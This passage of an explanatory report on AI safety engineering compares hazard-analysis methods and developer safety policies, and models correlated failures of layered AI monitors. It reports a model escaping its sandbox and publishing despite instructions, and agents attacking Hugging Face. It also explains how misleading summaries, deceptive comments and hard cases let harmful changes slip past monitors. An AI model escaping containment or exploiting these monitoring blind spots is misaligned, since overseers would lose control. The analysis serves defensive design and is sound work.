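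The study describes three other patterns. When the company upgrades its model, the agent changes suddenly, but the monitor is still calibrated to the old model. As the agent writes more of the code, including the tests, its habits become the standard by which people and programs judge its later work. Reviewers who read the agent's explanation alongside its code may confirm the explanation instead of examining the code. The last two patterns also occur with human colleagues. Carlucci and colleagues considered two further patterns and dropped them, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality.

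Given these patterns, a company needs requirements that it checks repeatedly, because a safeguard that passed its test in January may have become less effective by June. The study suggests tracking the time from an alert to an intervention, the number and age of exceptions to the permissions, and the volume of the agent's changes relative to the reviewers' capacity. The company would give the full figures to a designated auditor in confidence and publish only summaries, since the details could help an attacker.

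### How far to trust the findings

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they could confirm little of this, because they had only public documents, which describe how companies say they work. FRAM in particular is meant for work that an analyst has observed. The study therefore identifies hazards that such a company could have, but cannot establish that any company has them. FRAM also assumes that people and machines are working as well as they can, so its patterns don't cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitors.

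Every stage requires judgement, from choosing the losses to setting the boundary of the system, and the analysts expect that others would produce different lists. They also used language models to propose loss scenarios and possible patterns. A person checked the results, but checking a list is a poor way to notice what is missing from it. The analysts argue that tests of the model alone would not have revealed the problems they found. This is plausible because the problems lie in the organisation. But the study has no comparison group, so it can't show that experienced engineers with a whiteboard would have missed them.

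*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* makes a similarly limited claim about coverage. It reports that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss, but that other systematic methods might find them too.

### Comparisons with failure-mode analysis

Other industries provide better evidence on that point. The usual alternative is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each component of a system could fail and work out the consequences.

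Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees in a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven and asked them to find safety requirements for the software in three systems: the train doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and an aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Each group used each technique once, on a different system each time, after two hours of training. The students didn't know the hypotheses. The average results were:

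| Technique | Share of all the requirements reported | Share of the types of requirement found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA was statistically significantly more effective than both FMEA (p = 0.021) and fault trees (p = 0.001), but it also took significantly longer. The students found 36 per cent more requirements with STPA than with FMEA and spent 23 per cent more time, so some of the advantage may come from the extra work.

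Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column recall, but its three shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, which suggests that they counted a requirement twice if two techniques produced it. The column therefore compares the lengths of the lists, and nobody knows how many requirements all three techniques missed. The results also rest on only nine group reports, written by students with little experience of safety analysis.

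In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) compared the two methods on a car's forward collision-avoidance system. One researcher had already applied STPA to the system. A second, who had not seen the results, applied FMEA using the same documents. STPA produced 22 hazards and FMEA 21, with 13 appearing on both lists. Some of the nine hazards unique to STPA came from interactions between components, while none of the eight unique to FMEA did. This fits Leveson's argument, but FMEA also found software faults, which her supporters had said it could not do. Because only one analyst applied each method, it is impossible to tell whether the differences came from the methods or the analysts.

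The overlap gives a rough idea of how much both missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times. The same sum for hazards is:

N ≈ (21 × 22) / 13 ≈ 36

The two lists contain 30 different hazards, so both methods would have missed about six more. The estimate assumes that the methods find hazards independently and that all hazards are equally easy to find. Obvious hazards are likely to appear on both lists, so the true number missed is probably higher. Either way, each method alone missed at least a quarter of the hazards, so a company with enough staff has good reason to use both.

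Earlier comparisons favoured STPA more strongly. Sulaman and colleagues describe one in which STPA yielded 19 safety requirements for a new air-traffic procedure that neither official analysis contained. In another, on an unmanned cargo spacecraft, STPA found every cause in the existing fault-tree analysis and some extra ones. But many of these studies were carried out by people who had helped develop STPA and knew what the older analyses had missed. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also favours STPA over functional hazard analysis, which examines how each of a system's functions could go wrong.

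The evidence reasonably supports using STPA on systems with a lot of software and many people in the loop. It is too limited to show that older methods are obsolete, and none of these comparisons involved an advanced AI system.

### Constraints without a measure of enough

Engineers who defend layers can accept most of these findings. They would object that the opening example only shows careless counting, since a monitor whose warning always comes after the harm fails on every demand. A competent risk analyst would give it a probability of failure of 1, and the calculation would show that the company had only one layer. Leveson's supporters can answer that the analyst has to notice the delay first, and that STPA makes people ask about the timing of every command. Both arguments are right, so the two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to.

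The more serious objection is that STPA yields constraints but doesn't measure whether they are sufficient. Sulaman and colleagues point out that it has no step for rating the severity of hazards or ranking them. FMEA does, by scoring severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 5 and multiplying the scores. A company with 22 unsafe control actions and a limited budget needs such a ranking, and also needs to know when the remaining risk is low enough to start using the agent. The nuclear objective trees have the same weakness.

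A score can mislead, though. In the collision-avoidance study, an attacker impersonating a sensor received the highest severity rating but a total of only 15 out of 125, because the analyst considered the attack very unlikely. Carlucci and colleagues left their hazards unranked because numbers based on public documents would have seemed more reliable than they were. That is a good reason for outsiders not to rank hazards, but the company has incident records and must eventually decide on a ranking.

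Constraints also need something to enforce them, and whatever does so can fail. The three constraints for H-4 implicitly allow for this, because the second applies once the first has been broken and the third once losses have occurred, much like levels of defence in depth. In practice, a company would probably use both approaches. It could use STPA to work out why a change should wait 60 minutes and what the safety team must be able to see and do in that time. It would still have to decide how often the hold may fail, or how often a hurried manager may override it, before it needs another safeguard.

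## Letting tests and deployment set the requirements

The companies that build frontier models would settle many of these questions by observation. They argue that nobody knows how a new model will fail until people have tested and used it, so its safeguards should depend on what it can do and how it behaves.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) supports this approach with the example of a model trained to work alone for long periods. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. In one case it left its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and published a result despite an instruction to post it only internally. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor before restoring limited access.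 It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior", so developers must combine tests with limited release, close monitoring and the ability to pause or reverse a deployment.

The new monitor addresses a requirement that OpenAI discovered by watching the model work. Many existing controls judge one action at a time, blocking some and asking the user to approve others. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that nobody would have approved, so OpenAI needed a requirement that covered the whole session.

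OpenAI then replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the remaining misses low in severity. This is modest evidence, because failures like these had prompted the safeguards, whereas SMIRK's testers used images that had played no part in its development. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use, but it didn't give the number of sessions, so readers can't estimate the failure rate.

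### How a capability threshold triggers a safeguard

Learning from use is too dangerous when the first failure could be a catastrophe. For harms of that size, developers rely on their if-then commitments and test whether a model has the abilities that would make the harm possible. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitments in the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of the AI company Anthropic. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, which set out levels of capability and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

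A company that tests only now and then also needs a margin, because a model can cross a threshold between tests. Anthropic measures a model's growth in effective compute, which combines the computing power that goes into training with the efficiency of the algorithms. If both increase threefold, effective compute increases ninefold. Suppose a company tests after every g-fold increase, and has shown that a model with b times the present effective compute would still be below the threshold. It can then continue to the next test as long as

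g < b

According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company used a g of 4 and a buffer of 6. It dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was too immature to predict how large a buffer should be.

Some thresholds are hard to define, such as Anthropic's threshold for AI that could automate AI research. A model crosses it if models like it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in pace and automation is a plausible reason. If effective compute normally grows by a factor of g in a year, doubling the pace means growth by g², so a ninefold increase would become an 81-fold one. Somebody still has to judge what the normal rate would have been and how much of the change to attribute to automation. Anthropic revised this threshold in April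 2026 and again in July, and admits that it has been difficult to put into practice.

OpenAI has proposed thresholds based on a simpler measurement. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, the company wants developers to show that they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a shared threshold. It favours perplexity, combined with other tests, as the basis for these thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

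PP = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of words in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave the i-th word before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower.

Perplexity yields a definite number, but no value corresponds to a particular danger, so a requirement based on it would be hard to trace to a hazard. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are also hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become more dangerous without crossing the threshold, which is presumably why OpenAI wants other tests as well.

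### From an objective to something checkable

The companies' current rules differ in how far they descend from an objective to a condition that somebody could check. Two of them can be traced through version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026):

| Step | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Keep catastrophic risks reliably low | Keep safeguards ahead of the risks from more capable models |
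| Threshold | A model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical or biological weapons | A model may have a Critical level of cyber capability |
| Safeguard | Classifiers that screen use of the model, access controls, security measures and a continuing search for ways around them | Monitoring whenever the model runs with access to tools |
| Check | The classifiers are at least as robust as the company's first ones | An alert goes out within 30 minutes, and staff pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 |

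OpenAI's requirement is easier to check, since an inspector could read the logs and time each response. It also has a clear trigger. On 7 August 2026 the company decided that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level, and it extended the monitoring from training and evaluations to all use of Astra with tools. The monitoring takes substantial computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored activity itself needs.

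The weak part is the link between the time limit and the harm. The first 30 minutes begin when the monitoring system detects something, so the limit doesn't apply to anything the system misses. The two periods add up to an hour, but OpenAI doesn't compare that hour with how quickly harm could occur. The derivation of the coding agent's 60-minute hold included that comparison.

Anthropic's requirement is easier to trace, because each safeguard corresponds to a stated threat. Testers can also compare new classifiers with the old ones. But a standard of "at least as robust as before" is only as good as the first version, and the comparison doesn't show how many attackers would still get through. For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but it does not quantify "significantly".

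Google DeepMind's framework also begins with dangerous capabilities, which it sorts into Critical Capability Levels. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York suggest that such levels could be a counterpart to the safety integrity levels used in other industries, although those are usually underpinned by industry standards, while AI developers set theirs under voluntary commitments. The paper discusses version 2.0 of the framework, from 2025, including the capabilities that need safeguards and the use of safety cases. Its account shows the same kind of trigger as in the other two companies' frameworks, but does not cover enough to compare their final checks.

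METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that three developers' policies had a similar outline. The policies typically provided for tests during training and before and after deployment, and they set conditions for halting if the safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic has since loosened its conditions.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

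Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this approach on 24 February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned of the policy's shortcomings as well as its benefits over more than two years of experience.

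The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company will not promise to follow the industry recommendations if its competitors do not, because it argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still commits to delay in some situations, such as when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

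Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy listed the controls required at each AI Safety Level. Anthropic now considers such lists "overly rigid" for future models and instead describes the argument that a developer should be able to make. For example, if AI systems have enough access to sabotage important work, the developer should make a strong argument that the systems will not make a later catastrophe substantially more likely. At first, this argument can rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. Later, it will probably need restricted access, monitoring, code review and evidence about how the systems tend to behave.

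The drawback of this flexibility is that no test can show a violation of "Make a strong argument" until somebody decides what counts as strong. "The vessel shall be safe" has the same defect. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide this for the company's own models. The company must publish a report on its risks every three to six months, but outside review is required only in certain cases.

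Some of Anthropic's plans are more concrete. Before AI can automate its research, the company intends its own testers to become better at finding ways around its safeguards than all the outsiders in its established reward programmes combined. It could check this by counting what each group finds.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released in May 2026 to comply with new laws, mostly covers models the company has already deployed externally or, for some risks, internally. At the time, OpenAI (2026) still called its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. By August, it wanted to go beyond the Preparedness Framework because developing and testing a model had become riskier.

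OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* followed on 28 September. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the scores it receives. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

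According to 卜's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend. For this training, people and automated tools would review the data, and the developer would adjust the graders that score the model. AI agents would find and repair tasks on which a model could score well without doing the job. The developer would also track whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

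To contain agents, developers would strengthen the sandboxes and the infrastructure beneath them, and continually attack both to find weaknesses. They would also store unalterable records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

For monitoring, developers would need a system with high recall for known kinds of misbehaviour. Recall, R, is the share of real cases that the monitor catches:

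R = c / (c + m)

Here c is the number of cases caught and m is the number missed. Testers can count both if they planted the cases. In a real training run, m includes only the misses that somebody discovers later, so true recall may be lower than measured recall.

Under the proposal, someone from another team would also look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissenting report, which the training team would have to answer. Each of the senior leaders who review the case could veto the run. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a second Chinese report, adds that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading other models, so that they can undo its effects.

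Under the proposal, the run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. This is one of the easiest parts of the proposal to check, since a tester could trigger an alert, leave it unanswered and see whether the run stops. It also removes a human step, because OpenAI's August rule relied on staff to pause the activity.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from one stage to the next. The company also considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet from inside. The requirement to block internet access is nearly as definite as the 44 bar for the pressure vessel. But unlike the vessel, which will face the same physics next year, the barrier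 may have to contain a new model that is better at escaping.

### The objection that the argument comes too late

Feakins, Habli and Morgan support safety cases but think AI researchers have adopted the term and left out much of the method. In other industries, engineers begin the safety case at the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system, while AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model.

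They trace much of this work to Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, whose *Safety Cases* (2024) focuses on deployment decisions but notes that developers could adapt the framework to training decisions. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute built on the group's work. One resulting template is for arguing that a model is safe because it cannot carry out dangerous cyberattacks.

An argument from inability can support a release decision, but it gives designers little guidance. If the next model has the ability, the argument fails, and designers can't learn from it what they should have built differently. Feakins and colleagues make a similar point about aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their development, not merely because test aircraft haven't crashed. For example, they want developers to consider, before building a new architecture, whether it would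 make a model's reasoning harder to read.

The criticism applies less to some proposals than to others. In *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues expect developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and they count design and training as development. OpenAI's proposal also applies before the model is finished, but it could still come too late to affect some choices, such as the architecture, which a company has already chosen by the time it starts reinforcement learning.

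Feakins and colleagues consider setting derived safety requirements one of the most significant challenges for advanced AI. In established industries, engineers derive detailed requirements from the obligations in regulations and standards. Frontier AI has no comparable standards, though companies have begun to ask for them. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on capabilities. thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Until such a body agrees on standards, each company will have to derive requirements from its own objectives.

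### From the top goal to the evidence

To show what they want, Feakins and colleagues drew an argument tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard way to diagram safety cases. It covers two hazardous events. One is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not. The other is output that could help somebody make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One path through the weapons branch runs as follows:

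| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Top goal | The AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in its operational context |
| Strategy | Argue over each hazardous event on the list |
| Goal | The developer sufficiently controls hazardous weapons-related output |
| Strategy | Argue over controls throughout the system's life |
| Goal | There are sufficient controls during development |
| Lower goal | Steps before the main training limit the model's ability to produce such output |
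| Evidence | Filtering the training data reduced harmful output by X per cent compared with earlier models |

Other paths cover training after the main stage, written rules for the model, restricted access and monitoring after release. The branch on deceptive alignment also covers development, deployment and the period afterwards. Its evidence includes measurements of how faithfully the model's stated reasoning reflects what it is doing, and of how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

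The tree makes gaps visible. A developer who tested the finished model thoroughly but did nothing about the training data would have an empty box under "development". A separate confidence claim addresses whether the list of hazardous events is complete, so a reviewer can challenge the list itself.

But every result in the tree is a placeholder. The tree doesn't specify how large X must be or define "sufficiently", so it doesn't give a checkable requirement, much like "limited speed" in the nuclear tree. Feakins and colleagues meant the tree as a basic illustration, and a real developer would fill in the numbers from tests.

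Developers already run largely the same tests, but somebody would set the limit beforehand. Suppose a developer requires filtering to cut harmful output by 90 per cent, and it achieves only 70 per cent (both figures are invented). The developer would then have to improve the filter, add another safeguard or justify the shortfall. Without that requirement, a developer who learned of the 70 per cent cut after training could report it as evidence of safety.

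### Whether early requirements aim at the wrong failures

Developers can reply that requirements written so early would often guard against the wrong failures. For example, the 2023 version of Anthropic's policy would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could replicate and adapt on its own. By October 2024, Anthropic had decided that this ability, at the level it first considered, didn't call for those safeguards, and it replaced the threshold with a checkpoint that prompts further tests and faster preparation.

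Anthropic explains that it chose the first threshold partly to have one in place while it learned more about the threats. The threshold was therefore a provisional guess, and its withdrawal is weak evidence against requirements that engineers derive from a worked-out path to harm. Feakins and colleagues don't want to freeze requirements either. They criticise a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into hard standards, because a safety case should change as engineers learn about the system.

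OpenAI's long-running model is better evidence for the developers, since it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. But another OpenAI incident supports the other side. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI designed new controls so that one compromised program could not by itself open a route to the internet. An engineer could have derived that requirement much earlier from the principle that each layer should hold when another fails, without knowing how a model would compromise the program.

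Neither side has compared its method with the other's. The developers rely on their own accounts of their models, and nobody knows what a thorough hazard analysis would have found beforehand. Feakins and colleagues rely on the record of other industries and haven't tried their tree on a real model. They also note that none of the AI safety-case work they surveyed had been through formal peer review, so the published research can't settle the matter yet.

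Learning from failure works only if people notice the first failure and can recover from it. OpenAI was able to pause its long-running model because access was limited and the company was monitoring it. Capability thresholds are meant for harms that may be irreversible, and they already require some top-down analysis, because people have to decide which abilities to measure before any model has caused the harm. The company with the coding agent could combine the two approaches by barring the agent's account from live systems before the first test, then using a month of supervised work to learn which actions the monitor should detect.

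## How independence between layers is defined and assessed

A company can derive sensible layers by any of these methods and still have much less protection than it thinks. The coding agent's budget, for example, works only if its three layers fail independently. Engineers can pursue independence in several ways, but none guarantees it.

### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Redundancy means having more equipment than a task needs, so that one item can fail without stopping the task. Diversity means using equipment of different kinds, and physical separation means putting distance or walls between items. Statistical independence is a property of the failures, not the equipment. Layers A and B are statistically independent if

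P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails)

In other words, learning that A has failed tells an engineer nothing about whether B has.

Suppose the pressure vessel has two identical relief valves. They are redundant, but the same sticky deposit can jam both. The designer replaces one valve with a bursting disc, a thin metal plate that ruptures at a set pressure, and puts it at the far end of the vessel. The two devices are now redundant, diverse and separate. But if the designer sized both from the same low estimate of the inflow, neither can release the gas fast enough when the inflow exceeds that estimate. If this happens on one demand in 100, the vessel loses its protection at least that often, no matter how good the devices are in other respects.

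ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's nuclear regulator, also concludes that redundancy protects against independent failures, but not against errors in design, software, manufacture or maintenance that affect every copy. The possibility of a common-cause failure therefore limits a system's reliability, however many duplicates it has. This is especially relevant to software, because copies of a program contain the same faults. A company that runs its monitor on two servers can cope if one breaks, but both copies will miss the same harmful change.

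### What nuclear regulators accept

The IAEA wants the five levels of defence to be independent "to the extent reasonably practicable", particularly Level 3, which prevents a core melt, and Level 4, which limits the consequences of one. The wording allows designers to keep a shared item when separating it would cost far more than the added safety justifies.

*Safety of new NPP designs* (2013), a study of new reactors by the Western European Nuclear Regulators Association, sets two conditions for independence. Equipment on one level must be able to do its job whatever the equipment on other levels does, even if that equipment fails. Equipment must also withstand the effects of the event that makes it necessary. A pump for removing floodwater fails the second condition if the flood can reach its motor. Designers can meet both conditions through diversity, physical separation and functional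 isolation, which stops faults and false signals from passing between connected systems.

For each event that could start an accident, the analyst identifies the equipment that each level relies on and shows that this equipment is adequately independent of the equipment used by the other levels. WENRA expects the analyst to support this claim with deterministic analysis, probabilities and engineering judgement. Power supplies, cooling and control systems need particular attention because they often serve several levels.

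Some sharing between levels is unavoidable. The containment building and the reactor vessel each serve several levels because it would not be reasonable to build a separate one for each. WENRA also allows the same backup power supply to be used for preventing core melt in multiple-failure accidents and for responding to a melted core, because another supply would probably add little reliability.

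The regulators also require designers to assume that certain common-cause failures will happen. For example, a designer must assume that all the main emergency generators fail together, and provide another supply of a different kind. WENRA applies this assumption only to duplicates within one safety system, and expects other design measures to prevent a single cause from disabling several different systems. Its conditions for independence also leave out administrative procedures. An AI developer would need to cover both common-cause failures across systems and administrative procedures, since its layers are usually different systems and one of them may be a person following a procedure.

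### One event against several levels

The Fukushima Daiichi accident shows why the condition about the initiating event matters. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake cut the Japanese plant off from the grid. The three operating reactors shut down automatically and the emergency diesel generators started, as designed. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami flooded the site. It was much higher than the plant was designed to withstand, and it disabled most of the generators, the switchgear that distributes their power and many of the batteries. Much of this equipment was in basements. The staff could not keep the reactors cool, and all three cores melted.

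The plant had redundant generators. A few used air cooling instead of seawater and stood elsewhere, which provided some diversity and separation. Two of these survived the flood but could not supply power to their reactors, because the water had reached the switchgear they depended on.

The loss of power also weakened Level 4, because the staff could not read many of their instruments and struggled to open the valves that relieve pressure in the containment. Hydrogen from reactor 3 probably travelled through shared ventilation pipes into the building of reactor 4, which was out of service, and exploded there. At Level 5, the emergency centre about five kilometres away lost power and communications, and officials abandoned it as radiation rose.

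The event that cut the plant's grid connection also caused the flooding, so the generators were most likely to fail when the plant most needed them. An analyst who gave each of two generators a failure probability of one in 1,000 (an invented figure) and assumed the failures were independent would have missed this shared cause and put the probability of losing both at one in a million.

SGH's *Evaluation of Design Robustness of Nuclear Installations Against External Hazards*, an engineering firm's summary of a publication on reactor design, lists the independence of the levels among the lessons of the accident. GRS's *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*, a planning document for a guide to the IAEA's revised requirements, calls for special attention to whether the safety systems are independent of the equipment for dealing with a molten core.

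### How carmakers and chemical engineers check a claim

Car engineers assess independence through dependent-failure analysis, a formal procedure in ISO 26262, the main standard for electrical and electronic safety in road vehicles. A carmaker may divide a demanding safety requirement between two elements and develop each to a less demanding level, but only after showing that the elements are sufficiently independent. The analyst looks for common causes of failure and for cascading failures, in which one element's failure causes another's.

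The standard uses "freedom from interference" to mean only the absence of cascading failures, which is a weaker property than independence. A guard that the AI component cannot disrupt is free from interference, even if both have the same blind spot.

The analyst examines how two elements could be coupled. They might share a power supply or an input, contain identical parts, be exposed to the same heat or vibration, or share a mistake introduced during development. They might also affect each other through a communication link or an unintended connection. Engineers then prevent or control each plausible coupling and check that the measures work.

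In SMIRK, the simulated braking system, the pedestrian detector and the familiarity check must both accept an object before the car brakes, so they act as two layers against ghost braking. The layers have two couplings of this kind, because both use the same camera image and both were trained on images of the same three figures.

Chemical engineers count only independent layers, and they leave out a layer when its independence is in doubt. A layer has to detect the problem, decide what to do and act, and it normally gets no separate credit if it shares one of these parts with a layer already counted. For example, an alarm and an automatic control may run on the same computer. If each fails on one demand in ten, counting both gives a combined failure rate of one in a hundred. Under a strict version of the rule, the analyst counts only one and uses one in ten. IEC 61511, the safety standard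 for the process industries, also limits the credit for an ordinary control system to a tenfold reduction in risk.

With the cautious rule, the analyst doesn't need to estimate how strongly the failures are related. The rule may undercount the real protection, but that error is on the safe side. It also encourages designers to build protection separately from control. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes how the ATLAS particle detector at CERN has a dedicated safety system that can put equipment into a safe state independently of the routine controls.

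Under the same rule, the coding agent's review of its own work would get no credit as a layer, because the agent that made the mistake would be looking for it with the same model and information.

### Six questions about two AI safeguards

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed design for layered AI safeguards, describes independence as "an engineering aspiration, not a default fact". Layers fail together when they share training data, base models, infrastructure or the categories that define what a policy forbids. Combined with the industrial rules, this list suggests six questions to ask about any pair of safeguards.

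Suppose the company adds an AI reviewer that reads each finished change before the engineer does. The following table compares it with the existing monitor:

| What they may share | Question | How both could fail at once |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did both learn to recognise harm from the same examples? | The examples contain no deletion disguised as a routine clean-up |
| Base model | Did the company build both on one underlying model, perhaps the agent's own? | A misleading comment in the code deceives that model |
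| Inputs | Do both rely on the same description of the change? | The agent's summary leaves out the harmful step |
| Infrastructure | Do both need the same server, login service or activity log? | The log stops recording, and both find nothing suspicious in it |
| Policy author | Did one team decide what both should block? | The team forgot to mention customers' backup copies |
| Operator | Can one person or account reconfigure both? | A hurried manager grants an exemption that covers both |

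The first two questions are harder to answer for AI than for most machinery. A company may buy its monitor and its reviewer from different suppliers without learning what data each supplier used. The two suppliers may also have adapted the same freely available model. Using different suppliers provides some nominal diversity, but the company should assume these couplings exist until it has evidence that they don't.

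The remaining four are easier to investigate, and the draft nuclear principles suggest remedies. ONR expects the most important safety systems to detect faults in diverse ways, preferably by measuring different variables. For the coding agent, the monitor could read the code while the reviewer runs it on a copy of the database and checks which records disappear, so that a misleading summary would not affect either check.

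ONR also treats a service that supports a safety measure as part of that measure, unless the measure would still work without it. If two AI safeguards need the same log to work, the log is part of both. No one, including the operator, should be able to change a safety system's settings except through secure, strictly controlled maintenance arrangements.

These questions can expose a dependence but can't establish independence. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes seven layers for protecting government chatbots, based on ideas from fields as different as immunology and aviation. Patil multiplies the layers' failure probabilities, allowing for some correlation, and argues that layers with fewer features in common will have less correlated failures. In simulation, the four layers tested together still missed 27 per cent of the attack scenarios. Reducing common features is reasonable design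 advice, but two safeguards with none in common can still be weak against the same attacks. Engineers need a model of joint failure to see how much that matters.

### Assuming that a fixed share of failures is common

The simplest such model, the beta-factor model, comes from nuclear engineering. It assumes that a fraction β of each item's failures comes from causes that disable every similar item at once, while the rest occur independently. If each item fails on a fraction Q of demands, the chance that two fail together is approximately

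P(both fail) ≈ βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

Suppose each of two relief valves fails on one demand in 100, and a tenth of those failures come from common causes. Both then fail on 0.001 + 0.000081 ≈ 0.0011 of demands, about 11 times the 0.0001 given by multiplying their individual failure rates. A third identical valve would lower this only to about 0.0010, because the common causes disable it too.

Engineers can estimate β by counting failures. For example, if 95 failure events at plants with paired valves involved one valve and 5 involved both, then 105 valves failed in total. Ten of those failed together with the other valve in their pair, so β is 10 / 105, or about 0.095.

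Simultaneous failures are rare, so the count needs records from many plants over many years. According to its *CCF Parameter Estimates*, Idaho National Laboratory searches the event reports of American nuclear plants and two collections of equipment-failure records. Ma and Kvarfordt (2022) revised the analysis for the country's nuclear regulator in *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update*, which uses the 15 years of data up to 2020 to reflect current industry performance. The laboratory reports alpha factors, which give the share of failure events that involve one item, two items, and so on. These are more informative than a single β, because a common cause may disable only two pumps out of four.

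Nuclear analysts who lack data on a component have often started with a β of about 0.1. IEC 61508 includes a scoring method that gives roughly 0.01 to 0.1 for sensors and valves, with lower values for well-separated and diverse equipment. So even when engineers design equipment to resist common-cause failures, they expect roughly one in a hundred to one in ten failures to also affect the duplicates.

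These values are unsuitable for an AI safety case because they describe similar pieces of hardware, whereas the coding agent's layers are a permission system, a language model and a person. These layers fail at different rates, so it isn't clear which layer's failures β would be a fraction of. A developer that replaces its models every few months would also struggle to collect 15 years of relevant records.

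### When some demands are hard for every layer

The beta-factor model treats joint failures as the result of a shared cause, such as a flood or a bad batch of parts. Eckhardt and Lee showed in 1985 that when separate teams write programs to the same specification, the programs' failures can be correlated even without a shared cause.

Their model gives every demand x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a program from one of these teams fails on it. The teams work separately, so two programs fail independently on any given demand, and the chance that both fail on it is θ(x)². Averaging over all the demands that the system faces gives

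P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

E means the average over demands, and Var(θ), the variance, measures how much the difficulty varies. The first term is the result for independent failures. The variance can't be negative, so under this model two separately written programs never do better than independence on average. They match it only if all demands are equally difficult.

For example, suppose that 90 per cent of demands are easy, with θ = 0.01, and 10 per cent are hard, with θ = 0.91. The average failure rate of one program is

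0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.1

Two independent layers that each failed this often would fail together on 0.01 of demands. But the rate in the model is

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² ≈ 0.083

The second layer therefore fails on 83 per cent of the demands that the first fails on. Reaching a joint failure rate of 0.0001, the limit for the coding agent's whole stack, would take 74 layers of the same kind in this model, compared with four if their failures were independent.

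The model applies to AI safeguards if some harmful actions are inherently harder to recognise than others, as well-disguised deletions surely are. Two monitors from rival suppliers could then pass all six questions and still miss the same deletions. How often the layers fail together also depends on the mix of demands. Two layers that fail together on 8 per cent of ordinary demands would fail together on 83 per cent of demands from an attacker who sends only hard cases.

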